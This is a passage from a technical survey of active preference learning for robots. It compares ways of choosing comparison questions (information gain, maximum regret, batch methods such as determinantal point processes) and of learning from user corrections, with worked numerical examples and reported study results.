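Bıyık and colleagues state this guarantee for their method, assuming that the questions come from a finite pool and that sampling introduces no errors. It also needs a correct answer model. But the theorem they rely on applies to a list of questions fixed before the learner hears any answers, whereas their learner chooses each question based on earlier answers. Golovin and Krause (2010) developed a theory for that situation in *Adaptive Submodularity*. It requires a stricter form of diminishing returns, in which no answer the person might give can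 make another question more valuable.

Information gain does not have this stricter property, as the example of the two owners shows. After one choice of the safer option, asking about the same pair again is worth 0.21 bits. If the person then chooses the faster option, the two answers cancel out and the question is worth 0.47 bits again. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, confirm that the rules in common use lack the property. They add that information gain has no known guarantee, citing the later journal article by Bıyık and colleagues. The 63% figure therefore holds for a list fixed in advance, while the support for greedy choice during a conversation comes from experiments.

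Volume removal has a guarantee of the same kind, but it covers only how much volume is removed, and a learner can remove volume without learning anything. Even a guarantee on the number of bits of information gained does not ensure that the robot behaves well, because some of that information may be about differences between weights that never affect what the robot does.

### When exact weights are not worth the answers

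Suppose a speed limit in the owner's home leaves the robot with only two trajectories past the laptop. Their features are (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the first is safer and slower. The robot can still show faster movements on a screen when it asks questions. After a few answers, it assigns a probability of 0.45 to the cautious owner (3, 1), 0.45 to the slightly less cautious owner (2, 1), and 0.10 to the impatient owner (1, 3).

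The cautious owner and the slightly less cautious one both want the safer trajectory, so the robot only needs to find out whether its owner is the impatient one. It could ask the owner to compare the two trajectories it can use, which gives ψ = (1, −1). It could also ask about a pair with ψ = (2, −5), in which the safer option is half a metre per second slower. This second question mainly distinguishes the cautious owner from the slightly less cautious one, but a learner that chooses the question with the highest information gain would ask it, because it yields 0.24 bits against 0.16 for the first.

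If the learner has already ruled out the impatient owner, it would need about six more answers to the ψ = (2, −5) question, on average, to be 95% sure which of the other two owners it was serving. None of those answers could change the robot's behaviour unless the owner later lifted the speed limit.

*Improving through Interaction* (2026) points out a related drawback for the person answering. Information gain rewards uncertainty and ignores quality. Late in a session, the learner has a good estimate of the weights and looks for trajectories about which that estimate is neutral. Because the estimate is close to the truth, the person is nearly neutral about them too. Someone who has answered many questions may therefore keep seeing mediocre options, even though the robot could by then show good ones.

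### Asking about the behaviour that would follow

In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) choose questions by how badly the robot could go wrong. They define regret as the cost of the path the robot would choose divided by the cost of the best (lowest-cost) path, with both costs calculated using the person's true weights. Unlike the regret that Jain and colleagues add up over rounds, this measure compares two possible sets of weights before the robot has acted on either.

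For each pair of sampled weight vectors, their method finds the best path under each and calculates the regret in both directions. It multiplies the sum by the probabilities of the two vectors, so that an unlikely person does not dominate the choice, and shows the person the two paths from the highest-scoring pair. Ellis and colleagues write the same idea for rewards. If trajectory ξ is best for weights w and ξ′ is best for w′,

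score = P(w) × P(w′) × [ R_w(ξ) − R_w(ξ′) + R_w′(ξ′) − R_w′(ξ) ]

In the speed-limit example, the cautious owner and the impatient owner would each lose 2 from the wrong trajectory, so that pair of candidates scores 0.45 × 0.10 × 4 = 0.18. The slightly less cautious owner would lose only 1, so the pair of that owner and the impatient owner scores 0.45 × 0.10 × 3 = 0.135. The cautious and the slightly less cautious owner have the same best trajectory, so their pair scores zero. The learner therefore asks about the two trajectories that the robot can use, and never asks a question to separate those two owners.

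Wilde and colleagues checked how common such cases are by drawing 3,000 random weight vectors for the simulated car. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting paths fell into a few clusters, so many different weights led to nearly the same driving. They then ran 200 simulated sessions of ten questions on each of three tasks: the car, the car with extra features, and a 19-weight task in which a mobile robot crosses a building with 18 marked areas.

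| Task | Path error with information gain | Path error with maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| Car, 4 features | Slightly lower in the last two questions | Lower from question 2 to question 8 |
| Car, extra features | Median about 0.05 after 10 questions | Close to 0 after 8 questions |
| Mobile robot, 19 weights | Median 0 after 8 questions, but mean about 0.15 | Close to 0 in nearly all sessions after 5 questions |

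Path error is how much more the learned path costs than the best path, as a share of the best path's cost. On the mobile robot, the two methods estimated the weights equally badly, but maximum regret found the right path in nearly every session. It did not have to learn the weights of areas that no sensible path would cross.

The questions were also easier to answer. On the first car task, the simulated person picked the truly better path with an average probability of 0.94, compared with 0.84 when information gain was used to choose the questions. On the mobile robot, both methods reached 0.99. The method needs no separate term to favor easy questions, because two paths that are each best for a different person tend to differ in ways that matter.

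The two methods did not always choose from the same candidates. On the car tasks, information gain picked from 500,000 pairs of random paths, while maximum regret picked from pairs of 200 paths, each the best for some set of weights. Wilde and colleagues report that giving information gain those better paths did not change its results there. On the mobile robot, information gain performed very poorly with random paths, so both methods used the same pool of between 5 and 32 paths per route. Because there were so few paths to tell apart, five questions are less remarkable than they would otherwise be for a task with 19 weights.

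Their results also bear on how to judge a learner. For the car, they compared errors in the scene used for learning with errors in five other scenes. Path error in the first scene predicted path error in the others well (correlation 0.92), but weight error predicted it poorly (0.28). With the extra features, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27. Alignment, on which weight error is based, is therefore a weak guide to driving in new scenes unless it is almost perfect. On the mobile robot, neither measure predicted errors on other routes, because knowing how someone feels about one corridor doesn't help on a route that uses another.

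A practical drawback of maximum regret is that it needs a planner that can find the best trajectory for any weights. It also assumes that the goal is to find one best trajectory, but a designer may want to rank many trajectories or use the reward function elsewhere.

### A rule that takes the designer's goal as an input

Ellis and colleagues let the designer define how alike two reward functions are by supplying a function f(w, w′) that is high when the difference between the weights w and w′ does not matter. Ideally, the learner would ask the question that brings its estimate closest to the true weights by this measure. Because the true weights are unknown, it draws two weight vectors independently from the belief and treats one as the truth. If two such draws are usually alike, the belief is precise enough for the designer's purpose, even if the exact weights are still uncertain.

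The score of a question is the expected value of f after the answer, which simplifies to

score = sum over answers a of [ average of P(a | w) × P(a | w′) × f(w, w′) ] / p(a)

Both averages use the current belief, so the learner can score every candidate question with one sample, without computing a new belief for each possible answer.

For the owner with the speed limit, f can be 1 when two weight vectors have the same best trajectory and 0 when they don't. Before the next question, two draws agree with a probability of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Each question raises this figure by a different amount:

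| Question | Information gain | Expected agreement after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| ψ = (2, −5), outside the speed limit | 0.24 bits | 0.84 |
| ψ = (1, −1), the two usable trajectories | 0.16 bits | 0.86 |

The generalised rule therefore selects the question with the lower information gain. If the designer instead sets f to the logarithm of the probability of w after the answer, the formula becomes information gain, so the older rule is the special case in which every difference between weights counts.

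The rule is most useful when the robot learns in one setting and works in another. One similarity measure that Ellis and colleagues tested counts two reward functions as alike if each predicts the other's answers to questions typical of the setting where the robot will work. Another compares how the two reward functions rank a set of typical trajectories. In one test, a simulated robot arm learned where to hold a spoon for a patient. The questions were about one model of arm, but the reward function was meant for a different model. The rule beat information gain in this test and on artificial data with 15 features.

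They also tested it on text. The learner asked simulated readers to compare comments from an online forum for veterinary questions, and then predicted the same readers' judgements of comments about philosophy. The generalised rule again did better than information gain. But the function based on predicted answers did better than the function based on rankings, even when both were scored by rankings. Ellis and colleagues suspect that the greedy shortcut caused this, because the reversal appeared only after many questions. Choosing f to match the goal is a sensible start, but it doesn't ensure the best result.

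All three tests used answers from the standard answer model, tuned so that about 95% of the answers agreed with the true reward. Wilde and colleagues also used only simulated people and named a study with real people as the next step. So the evidence for these two rules is weaker than the evidence for preferring information gain to volume removal.

### A recent test with people

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) combined the two approaches and tested the result with people. The method still scores questions by information gain but generates the candidates differently. It samples weight vectors from the belief, keeps a few that point in very different directions, and computes the best trajectory for each. It then calculates the information gain of every pair of these trajectories. As with maximum regret, each option is what some plausible person would want.

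The method also changes the scene. For a robot arm at a table, the program rearranges the simulated objects to look for a layout in which the best pair has a higher information gain. For a delivery robot, it changes the surfaces of the streets. In simulation, the correlation between the learned and true rewards passed 0.95 after four questions on a lunar landing task and after ten on a task where an arm carries coffee across a cluttered table.

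Twenty-five people then answered six questions per task with each of three methods. One comparison method also used information gain, but chose from random movements in random scenes. The other showed variations on the robot's current best guess.

| Median result | CRED | Information gain over random movements | Variations on the best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the true reward, table task | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
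| Correlation with the true reward, delivery task | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing, out of 7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

All of CRED's advantages were statistically significant except its lead in accuracy over random movements on the table task, where a few people's results were very different from the rest. The first two methods use the same scoring rule, so the difference between their results must come from the candidate movements. If all the candidates are aimless, even a good rule can only choose an aimless movement, and people found those harder to compare.

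The researchers assigned the participants' preferences, telling them to keep the arm away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt, so that there would be a true reward to measure against. The study therefore shows that people can teach an assigned preference in six questions, which is probably easier than working out what they want while they answer. Tung and colleagues suggest that some participants may also have misunderstood what to judge, which could explain the unusual results on the table task. Merker and colleagues guard against such confusion in their coffee-carrying study by telling some participants, before the questions begin, which feature the robot is unsure about.

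Finding better candidate questions takes more computation. For every question, CRED searches over scenes and, within each scene, over pairs of trajectories, and Tung and colleagues name this as a limitation of the method. If a learner runs this search between answers, the person may answer several fewer questions but spend more time overall, because they have to wait for each one.

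## Choosing several questions at once

A learner can choose a batch of questions before the person answers any of them, so that the person doesn't have to wait before every question. After the person answers the whole batch, the learner updates its belief and prepares the next one. Biyik and colleagues point out that several people can also split a batch and answer at the same time, provided they want roughly the same thing from the robot. The drawback is that the learner cannot use earlier answers in a batch to choose later questions in the same batch.

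### Why the ten best questions make a poor batch

Choosing the ten questions with the highest information gain usually produces ten nearly identical questions. Information gain changes smoothly with ψ, the difference between the options' features, so questions with almost the same ψ as the best one score almost as well. A pool of 500,000 random pairs is likely to contain many of them.

In the laptop example, the cautious owner and the impatient owner usually give opposite answers to question B, and each gives their usual answer 95% of the time. Asking the question once provides 0.71 bits on average. If the learner puts it in a batch twice, the second copy adds only 0.17 bits on average, for a total of 0.88. Because only two owners are possible, no number of questions can provide more than 1 bit, yet adding up the separate scores of ten copies would give 7.1 bits.

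The learner should instead score the batch as a whole:

information gain of a batch = H(weights) − average over all sequences of answers of H(weights after those answers)

*Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) proves that the sum of the separate scores exceeds this joint gain by exactly the overlap between the answers, which is the information they give about one another. For two copies of question B, the overlap is 1.43 − 0.88 = 0.55 bits. A good batch has questions that score well separately and whose answers overlap little.

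Repetition among the questions can slow learning considerably. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, studied a related problem in which a program chooses images of handwritten digits to have labelled. They put three copies of every image in the pool, with slight random noise added. A program that took the ten highest-scoring images in each round then learned more slowly than one that chose images at random.

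### Why the learner cannot search for the best batch

A pool of 500,000 questions contains about 3 × 10⁵⁰ different batches of ten. Biyik and colleagues first cut the pool to the 200 questions with the highest individual information gain, which still leaves 2.25 × 10¹⁶ batches. A computer that scored a million batches per second would need about 700 years to score them all. Each score also requires an average over the 1,024 possible sequences of ten answers.

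Shortening the pool to the top 200 questions can make the batch less varied. The question ranked 201st is excluded even if it covers something that none of the first 200 do. If all 200 are about the same trade-off, every question in the batch will be too.

### Five ways to choose from the shortlist

The five methods that Biyik and colleagues compare avoid the joint calculation. They use only the separate scores and the distances between the ψ of different questions. A small example with two features shows how they differ. The learner must choose two of these four candidates:

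| Candidate | ψ | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 0.70 bits |
| b | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.68 bits |
| c | (0, 1) | 0.50 bits |
| d | (0.2, 0.9) | 0.45 bits |

Candidates a and b mainly concern the first feature, while c and d mainly concern the second.

Greedy selection takes the questions with the highest scores, as if their answers were unrelated. It chooses a and b, whose scores add up to 1.38 bits, compared with 1.20 for a and c. But the joint gain is the sum minus the overlap, so a and c are the better batch if the overlap between a and b is more than 0.18 bits larger than the overlap between a and c. This is very likely because a and b are so similar.

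Medoid selection groups shortlisted questions with similar ψ into clusters, one for each place in the batch. It then takes the medoid of each cluster, the member with the smallest average distance to the others. Biyik and colleagues do not use the cluster's average because there may be no pair of trajectories with that ψ. In the example, the clusters are {a, b} and {c, d}. Either member of a two-member cluster can be the medoid, so the method might return b and d. The scores do not affect which questions are chosen from the shortlist.

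Medoids lie in the middle of their clusters, so they are closer together than they need to be. Boundary medoid selection therefore finds the convex hull of the shortlist, the smallest convex shape that encloses every ψ, and discards the questions whose ψ is not on its boundary before forming the clusters. In the example, all four candidates lie on the boundary, so this step removes nothing. The same tends to happen when there are many features, because nearly every point in a high-dimensional cloud lies on its boundary.

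Successive elimination finds the two questions in the shortlist that are closest together, removes the one with the lower score, and repeats this until only the batch is left. Candidates a and b are the closest pair, at a distance of 0.14, so b is removed. Candidates c and d are next, at 0.22, so d is removed, and the batch is a and c. Reducing 200 questions to ten takes 190 removals.

The highest-scoring question wins every comparison, so it always reaches the batch. But the method doesn't compare how much information it discards with how much variety it gains. Suppose three candidates remain for two places. Two are one unit apart and score 0.70 and 0.68 bits, and the third is three units away from both and scores 0.05. Successive elimination removes the question that scores 0.68 and keeps the one that scores 0.05. This case is unlikely in practice, since all the questions on a shortlist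 of the best 200 should have fairly high scores.

### Determinantal point processes

The fifth method does weigh scores against variety. A determinantal point process is a probability distribution over sets that favours sets whose members differ from one another. It starts from the similarity of each pair of questions i and j:

S_ij = exp(−|ψ_i − ψ_j|² / (2σ²))

This is 1 for identical questions and approaches 0 as they move apart. The constant σ sets how far apart two questions must be to count as different. The learner then combines similarity with the scores q in a table of numbers called the kernel:

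L_ij = q_i^(γ/α) × S_ij × q_j^(γ/α)

A larger γ gives more importance to the scores, and a larger α gives more importance to variety. In the simplest case both are 1, so that each score enters once and L_ij = q_i × S_ij × q_j. The probability of a batch is then proportional to the determinant of the part of the kernel that belongs to its questions. For a batch of two, this is

determinant = L_ii × L_jj − L_ij² = q_i² × q_j² × (1 − S_ij²)

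The determinant is large when both scores are high and the similarity is low. If the two questions are identical, it is zero, whatever their scores. With σ = 0.5, the six possible batches in the example come out as follows:

| Batch | Distance | Similarity | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, c | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| b, c | 1.27 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| a, d | 1.20 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| b, d | 1.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
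| a, b | 0.14 | 0.96 | 0.017 |
| c, d | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.009 |

Before rounding, the pair a and c has a value of 0.122 and the pair b and c has 0.115, so a and c is the most probable batch. It is about seven times as probable as a and b.

The learner could draw a batch at random from this distribution. Biyik and colleagues instead look for its mode, the most probable batch, which is faster to approximate. Finding the mode exactly is again NP-hard, so they build it up one question at a time:

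1. Start with the question that has the highest score, here a.
2. Try each remaining question as the next member and compute the determinant. Here c gives 0.122, d gives 0.099 and b gives 0.017.
3. Add the question with the largest determinant, and return to step 2 until the batch is full.

Since α is only an exponent on quantities that the search compares, it no longer affects the choice, so the designer doesn't have to set it. The worst-case guarantee for this search is weak. Biyik and colleagues also devised maximum coordinate rounding, a slower algorithm with a better guarantee. Even so, its determinant is only guaranteed to be within a factor of eᵏ of the best for a batch of k questions, or about 22,000 for a batch of ten. In tests with 200 random points, maximum coordinate rounding did at least as well as the simple search in 93% of cases with sets of three and 97% with sets of 20.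 They still used the simple search in their experiments because it is much faster for large batches.

The choice of σ can change the result. If σ is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the similarity of a and b falls to 0.37 and their determinant rises to 0.20, while the determinant for a and c stays at 0.12. The method then picks the same repetitive batch as greedy selection. The switch happens at a σ of about 0.16. As a rule of thumb, Biyik and colleagues set σ to the expected distance between nearest neighbours among ten points scattered at random in a cube with sides of length 1 and one dimension per feature.

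A rule like this works only if the designer has scaled the features sensibly. In the laptop example, the unit of clearance is 10 centimetres. If the designer measured clearance in single centimetres, every difference in clearance would become ten times as large, and distances between questions would depend almost entirely on clearance. The medoid methods and successive elimination also depend on scaling, because they use the same distances.

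Distances can also mislead because swapping a question's two options turns ψ into −ψ without changing the question. The swapped version of a has ψ = (−1, 0), which is at a distance of 2 from a, farther than any other candidate. The kernel formula as written gives this pair a determinant of 0.24, twice that of a and c, even though the second question repeats the first. Such near-copies should be common in a random pool, because the order of the two trajectories in a question is arbitrary. A designer can avoid selecting them together by also treating two questions as close when one is close to the swapped version of the other.

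### How the goal changed between 2018 and 2024

Bıyık and Sadigh introduced the first four methods in 2018. They noticed that successive elimination resembles an older statistical model of points that keep their distance from one another, and suggested determinantal point processes as a next step. Biyik and colleagues developed that suggestion and published all five methods together in 2024. The two papers define the best batch differently. In 2018, it is the batch with the highest value of

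H(answers, given the weights)

which is a conditional entropy. In 2024, it is the batch with the highest mutual information between answers and weights, which is another name for its information gain:

H(answers) − H(answers, given the weights)

The 2018 formula maximises the person's own uncertainty about what to answer, whereas the 2024 formula subtracts it. Read literally, the 2018 formula therefore favours questions on which people can only guess. It also doesn't penalise repetition, because once the weights are fixed, a person's errors on different questions are independent and the entropies add up. The best possible batch would then be the ten questions that score highest individually.

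Bıyık and Sadigh evidently had a different quantity in mind, the entropy of the answers as the learner predicts them, H(answers). Their program scores a question by the smaller of the two volumes that its possible answers would remove, and this score is highest when the learner expects an even split. The Stanford AI Lab's post on the 2018 paper explains that the aim is to find questions whose outcome is very uncertain given what the learner knows. H(answers) falls when questions repeat one another, but it still counts a person's guesswork as if it were something to learn.

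Two batches from the laptop example show the difference. One contains two copies of question A, whose options are identical, and the other contains two copies of question B.

| Measure of the batch | A twice | B twice |
|---|---|---|
| H(answers, given the weights), the 2018 formula | 2.00 bits | 0.57 bits |
| H(answers), the probable intention | 2.00 bits | 1.45 bits |
| Information gain, the 2024 formula | 0 bits | 0.88 bits |

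Both 2018 measures give the top rank to the batch that teaches the learner nothing. In practice, none of the five methods computes a joint formula, so the difference between measures matters only through the scores of single questions. These scores determine the shortlist and, in successive elimination and the determinantal method, which questions are kept. They came from volume removal in 2018 and from information gain in 2024.

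### What the 2018 theorem guarantees

Bıyık and Sadigh proved a guarantee for greedy selection and successive elimination relative to the best adaptive strategy, which waits for every answer before choosing the next question. With batches of b questions, both methods remove at least 1 − ε times as much volume as that strategy if they ask b × ln(1/ε) times as many questions. The theorem assumes that people answer exactly as the answer model describes, and it does not account for errors from sampling and optimisation.

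The proof relies on the fact that both methods always keep the highest-scoring question in the batch. Sadigh and colleagues had already shown that a learner that asks only that question in each round removes 1 − ε of the volume after ln(1/ε) times as many rounds. Bıyık and Sadigh then assume the worst case, in which the other b − 1 questions remove nothing.

The guarantee therefore gets worse in proportion to the size of the batch. A learner that asks one question at a time needs at most 30 questions to remove 95% as much as the best strategy removes with ten. With batches of ten, the limit rises to 300. The theorem would also hold for a batch made up of one good question and nine copies of it, so it is no reason to prefer successive elimination to greedy selection, even though successive elimination is designed to avoid copies. The theorem doesn't cover the two medoid methods, since either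 can leave out the highest-scoring question.

In *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (2019), Bıyık, Anari and colleagues extended the theorem to the determinantal method, arguing that the search for the mode begins with the highest-scoring question. The argument doesn't hold for their simulated car task, where they set γ to 0. This makes all the scores equal, so the first question need not be the best one.

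The theorem also concerns only the volume removed, so it does not apply to the 2024 versions of the methods, which use information gain.

Chen and Krause (2013) had earlier proved a stronger kind of result in *Near-optimal Batch Mode Active Learning and Adaptive Submodular Optimization*. They showed that a simple greedy strategy is competitive with the best possible batch strategy, and in some cases even with one that waits for each answer before choosing the next question. But their proof requires adaptive submodularity, the strict form of diminishing returns that information gain lacks, so the evidence for all five methods is experimental.

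### Accuracy with simulated people

In a small first comparison, Bıyık and Sadigh ran each of their four methods ten times on an abstract control problem, asking questions in batches of ten to simulated people who sometimes made mistakes. Successive elimination did best on average, followed by boundary medoids, medoids and greedy selection. Greedy selection was significantly worse than the other three, but successive elimination's lead over boundary medoids could have been due to chance. Successive elimination also led on two of the other five tasks, and the methods were hard to tell apart on the remaining three.

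Biyik and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale in 2024. They simulated the Fetch arm, the car, the tossing robot, a spacecraft landing on the moon (Lunar Lander) and a swimming robot. For each task they created 100 simulated people with random weights. Each person answered six batches of ten questions, or nine batches on Lunar Lander, which has the most features and is harder to learn. The simulated people never made mistakes, although the learner assumed they might.

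For comparison, Biyik and colleagues also tested simulated annealing, a random search that accepts some changes for the worse at first and fewer as it goes on. They used it to maximise the information gain of the whole batch, and let it run for up to as long as the slowest of the other methods. They ranked the methods by alignment over the whole session, so a method that learned quickly did better than one that caught up only at the end.

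| Place | Method | Exceptions to the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Determinantal point process | Successive elimination did best on Lunar Lander |
| 2 | Successive elimination | Level with simulated annealing on the car |
| 3 | Simulated annealing | Behind boundary medoids on the swimmer |
| 4 | Boundary medoids | None |
| 5 | Medoids | Level with greedy selection on Lunar Lander |
| 6 | Greedy selection | None |

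Apart from these exceptions, each method did significantly better than the ones below it. The order agrees with the smaller comparison from 2018 and with the reward-learning tests in the 2019 paper by Bıyık and colleagues. Those tests scored questions by volume removal and used four tasks, with 100 simulated people per task. After 30 questions, the determinantal method was ahead of the four older methods on every task except the abstract control problem, where successive elimination was level with it. The advantage of the determinantal method therefore does not depend on which rule scores the individual questions.

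Biyik and colleagues don't explain the exception on Lunar Lander. One possible cause is a poor value of σ, since the rule of thumb for σ depends on the number of features, and Lunar Lander has six while the other tasks have three or four. The 2019 paper tuned γ separately for each task and found that it made little difference, so γ is a less likely cause.

The ranking is limited evidence about real people. A simulated person who never makes mistakes always gives the same answer to the same question, so repeating a question adds no information. A real person's second answer can correct a mistake in the first, so the simulations may exaggerate how far greedy selection falls behind. The tests also compare methods on the same 100 simulated people, which makes them sensitive enough for a small lead to be statistically significant.

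### Batches compared with single questions

In principle, a learner that sees each answer before choosing the next question should need fewer questions than one that chooses them in batches. In Bıyık and Sadigh's tests on the abstract control problem, choosing one question at a time gave better alignment than any of the four batch methods for the same number of questions. All four still did better than choosing questions at random.

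On Lunar Lander and the tossing task, the learner that asked one question at a time did badly in both the 2018 and the 2024 simulations. Biyik and colleagues attribute this to failures of the optimisation program that the learner used to compose each question from scratch. The batch methods picked from 500,000 ready-made pairs instead. Biyik and colleagues expect that the same learner would beat their batch method if it chose from the same pool, but they did not run this comparison because it would have been too slow. Because the learners got their questions in different ways, these simulations don't show how many extra questions a batch method requires on the more realistic tasks.

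### A search that the comparison left out

Simulated annealing came third in the 2024 comparison, although it was the only method that tried to maximize joint information gain directly. A random search can visit only a tiny share of the 2 × 10¹⁶ batches in the time allowed, so this ranking does not count against the goal itself.

Kirsch and colleagues pursue the same goal more efficiently. Like the search for the mode, their method builds the batch one question at a time, but it scores each candidate by the joint information gain of the batch so far plus that candidate. They prove that the joint gain has diminishing returns, so the 63% guarantee for a greedy list applies to the finished batch. On ordinary images of handwritten digits, a program using this method in batches of ten needed 90 labelled images to reach 90% accuracy, while one that took the ten images with the highest individual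 scores in each round needed 120. For 95% accuracy, the figures were 200 and 250. All four figures are medians of six runs.

The calculation is feasible for comparison questions. Choosing ten from a shortlist of 200 takes 200 + 199 + … + 191 = 1,955 joint scores. Each comparison has only two answers, so ten comparisons have at most 1,024 answer sequences, while the number of sequences grows much faster for digits, which have ten possible labels. With 1,000 sampled weight vectors, the whole search needs about 400 million multiplications, fewer than the 500 million answer probabilities the learner first computes to score its pool of 500,000 questions.

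Such a search would have no σ to set, would not depend on the scale of the features, and would treat a question with its options swapped as a repeat. The 2024 comparison did not include it, so it is unclear whether the determinantal method is better than this more direct approach or only better than a short random search.

A batch chosen by joint gain can still contain very similar points. *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) gives an example in a region where the labels themselves are noisy. This can be reasonable under the answer model, where the second copy of question B adds 0.17 bits. But real people will probably remember their first answer and repeat it, so a rule that simply keeps questions dissimilar may work better with them than its lack of theory suggests.

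### Ten people and 150 questions

The 2018 paper reports the only test with human participants in this line of research, and the 2024 paper describes it in more detail. Ten people aged 18 to 53, none of whom had used the simulations before, answered 150 questions about the car and 150 about the tossing robot, in batches of ten. The researchers told them that the goal for the car was safe and efficient driving, but let them choose which of two baskets the tossing robot should aim for.

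On the car task, the learned weights were similar for most participants. Two participants' weights differed from the rest, and the learner was less certain about them. One would rather hit the other car than leave the road. The second regarded some collisions as near-misses and accepted them to go faster.

Preferences varied more in the tossing task. Three people preferred the nearer basket, and the rest aimed for the farther one. Some of the second group still preferred the nearer basket to missing both, while others preferred a long throw that missed, because it was at least an attempt at the farther basket. The weights remained uncertain for some participants, who did not know how to compare throws that landed between the two baskets.

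These differences fit what people said they wanted, which is some evidence that the method learns real preferences from imperfect answers. The study is much weaker evidence of how many questions are necessary. Biyik and colleagues report that 70 questions were enough for safe and sensible driving and 100 for reasonable tossing, but they judged this by watching the behaviour that the learned weights produced. In the driving demonstration, they fixed the car's speed and let the program optimise only the steering, and they produced tossing demonstrations for two of the ten participants.

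The study tested only one method, so it cannot show that batches of well-chosen questions did better than random ones. It also had no separate test questions, like those Katz and colleagues later gave their drivers, to measure how accuracy changed between the 10th and 150th questions.

The study used successive elimination to build batches and volume removal to score questions. In the 2024 simulations, the determinantal method with information gain performed better. Volume removal could also have made the questions harder for participants, since in later experiments it led to more pairs that people could not tell apart. The best method may therefore need fewer than 70 or 100 questions, but the simulations cannot be used to estimate how many fewer, because the simulated people made no mistakes.

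### Later work on batches

In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) also collect batches of trajectory pairs. They choose the pairs by optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics that selects a set of measurements to make the resulting estimates as precise as possible. Their guarantees concern regret and the quality of the final behaviour, which are closer to what an owner cares about than the volume in the 2018 theorem. They report that their method, using a small number of comparisons, competes with reinforcement learning that receives the true reward directly.

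Variety can also help within a single question. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) trains a simulated robot to open a drawer, using a vision-language model (one that processes both images and text) in place of the person. The model ranks groups of three observations. The robot succeeded in 93% of attempts on average when the observations came from different stages of the task, compared with 27% when the program picked them at random. The three runs with random groups had success rates of 0%, 15% and 65%, so three runs are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely. Ranking a group also differs from answering a batch of questions because the model views all three observations together.

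Batches can be larger when the learner is a reward model for text. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) trains such a model on comparisons of chatbot replies in batches of 50. Searching for the best batch is even less practical at that size, since a shortlist of 200 contains about 5 × 10⁴⁷ sets of 50. Fifty answers can also come in about 10¹⁵ different sequences, too many for a program that builds the batch by joint information gain to go through. It would have to estimate the gain from a sample, as Kirsch and colleagues do for their larger batches of images.

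## Learning from corrections to the learner's own proposals

Every method for choosing questions assumes that someone is willing to answer them. A robot already at work can also learn when its owner changes what it was about to do. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) named this coactive learning and developed a theory of it in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*. The person's option only has to be better than the learner's proposal, and the person never has to score it.

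Shivaswamy and Joachims use web search as their first example. A search engine lists pages A, B, C and D, and the user clicks on B and D. The order B, D, A, C would probably have served this user better, so the engine can treat it as a correction. They tested this idea on records of 16 students who had each looked up ten answers with Google. They moved the pages each student clicked to the top of the first list and compared the two lists using relevance judgements from five assessors. The corrected list was better in about 60% of cases and worse in about 10%. In most of the rest, the student had clicked only the top result or nothing. The pattern held even for students who had received Google's results in reverse order. At least in search, then, corrections inferred from ordinary behaviour are mostly improvements.

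### Adding up the differences

Jain and colleagues adapted the learning rule of Shivaswamy and Joachims to robot arms and called it the Trajectory Preference Perceptron. A perceptron is a very simple kind of learner that changes its weights by adding and subtracting feature lists. All the weights start at zero, and each round has four steps:

1. The robot receives a task and samples a set of trajectories with a randomised path planner.
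2. It scores each trajectory by w·φ and shows the person the one with the highest score.
3. The person accepts this trajectory or returns a better one.
4. The robot adds φ(returned) − φ(shown) to its weights.

Suppose the robot has to move a carton of eggs, and each trajectory has two features on a scale from 0 to 1, the carton's height above the table and how level it stays. With all weights at zero, every trajectory scores zero, so the robot picks one arbitrarily and shows a high, tilted path with features (0.6, 0.2). The person returns a lower, more level one with features (0.2, 0.5). The new weights are (0.2, 0.5) − (0.6, 0.2) = (−0.4, 0.3), which favour keeping the carton low and level.

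| Trajectory | Features | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown by the robot | (0.6, 0.2) | 0 | −0.18 |
| Returned by the person | (0.2, 0.5) | 0 | 0.07 |
| Another one in the sample | (0.3, 0.9) | 0 | 0.15 |

If the robot gets the same task again, it will propose the third trajectory, which neither side had picked out before.

The returned trajectory is now 0.25 ahead of the one the robot showed. A correction always shifts the gap between the two trajectories by the squared length of the difference between their features, here 0.4² + 0.3², whatever the weights were before. If earlier corrections had put the high, tilted path ahead by 1, the person would have to make this correction four times just to make the two equal.

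The perceptron stores one set of weights and no record of how well the corrections support each of them, so it has no belief in the sense used in earlier sections. But it takes very little computation. In a test on search rankings by Shivaswamy and Joachims, the perceptron took about 30 minutes, while a support vector machine (a standard ranking method) that they retrained as corrections came in took about 20 hours. The perceptron also had lower regret over most of the test.

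Jain and colleagues used far more than two features. They labeled each object with properties such as heavy, fragile, sharp, hot, liquid or electronic. Each combination of a property of the carried object and a property of a nearby object had four weights, three for the distance between the objects in each of three directions and one for whether the nearby object was directly underneath. Six properties gave 36 combinations and so 144 weights. Another 75 weights covered the arm's posture, the tilting and shaking of the carried object, and its distance from surfaces and from the goal.

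The counting argument used earlier for two-option questions implies that finding the direction of 219 weights to an alignment of 0.95 would take about 370 perfect answers. The robot can manage with far fewer corrections because it only needs a good trajectory for the task at hand, and most of the weights have no effect on a given task. The weights also apply to properties of objects rather than to particular objects, so a correction about carrying water near a laptop changes how the robot carries coffee past a television.

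### Three ways to return a better trajectory

Early proposals can be dangerous, so people first watch them in a simulator. They can then correct the robot in one of three ways.

The quickest way to correct the robot's proposal is re-ranking. A touch screen shows a sample of the robot's trajectories in order of score, and the person taps the first one that is better than the top one. This works only if the sample includes a better one.

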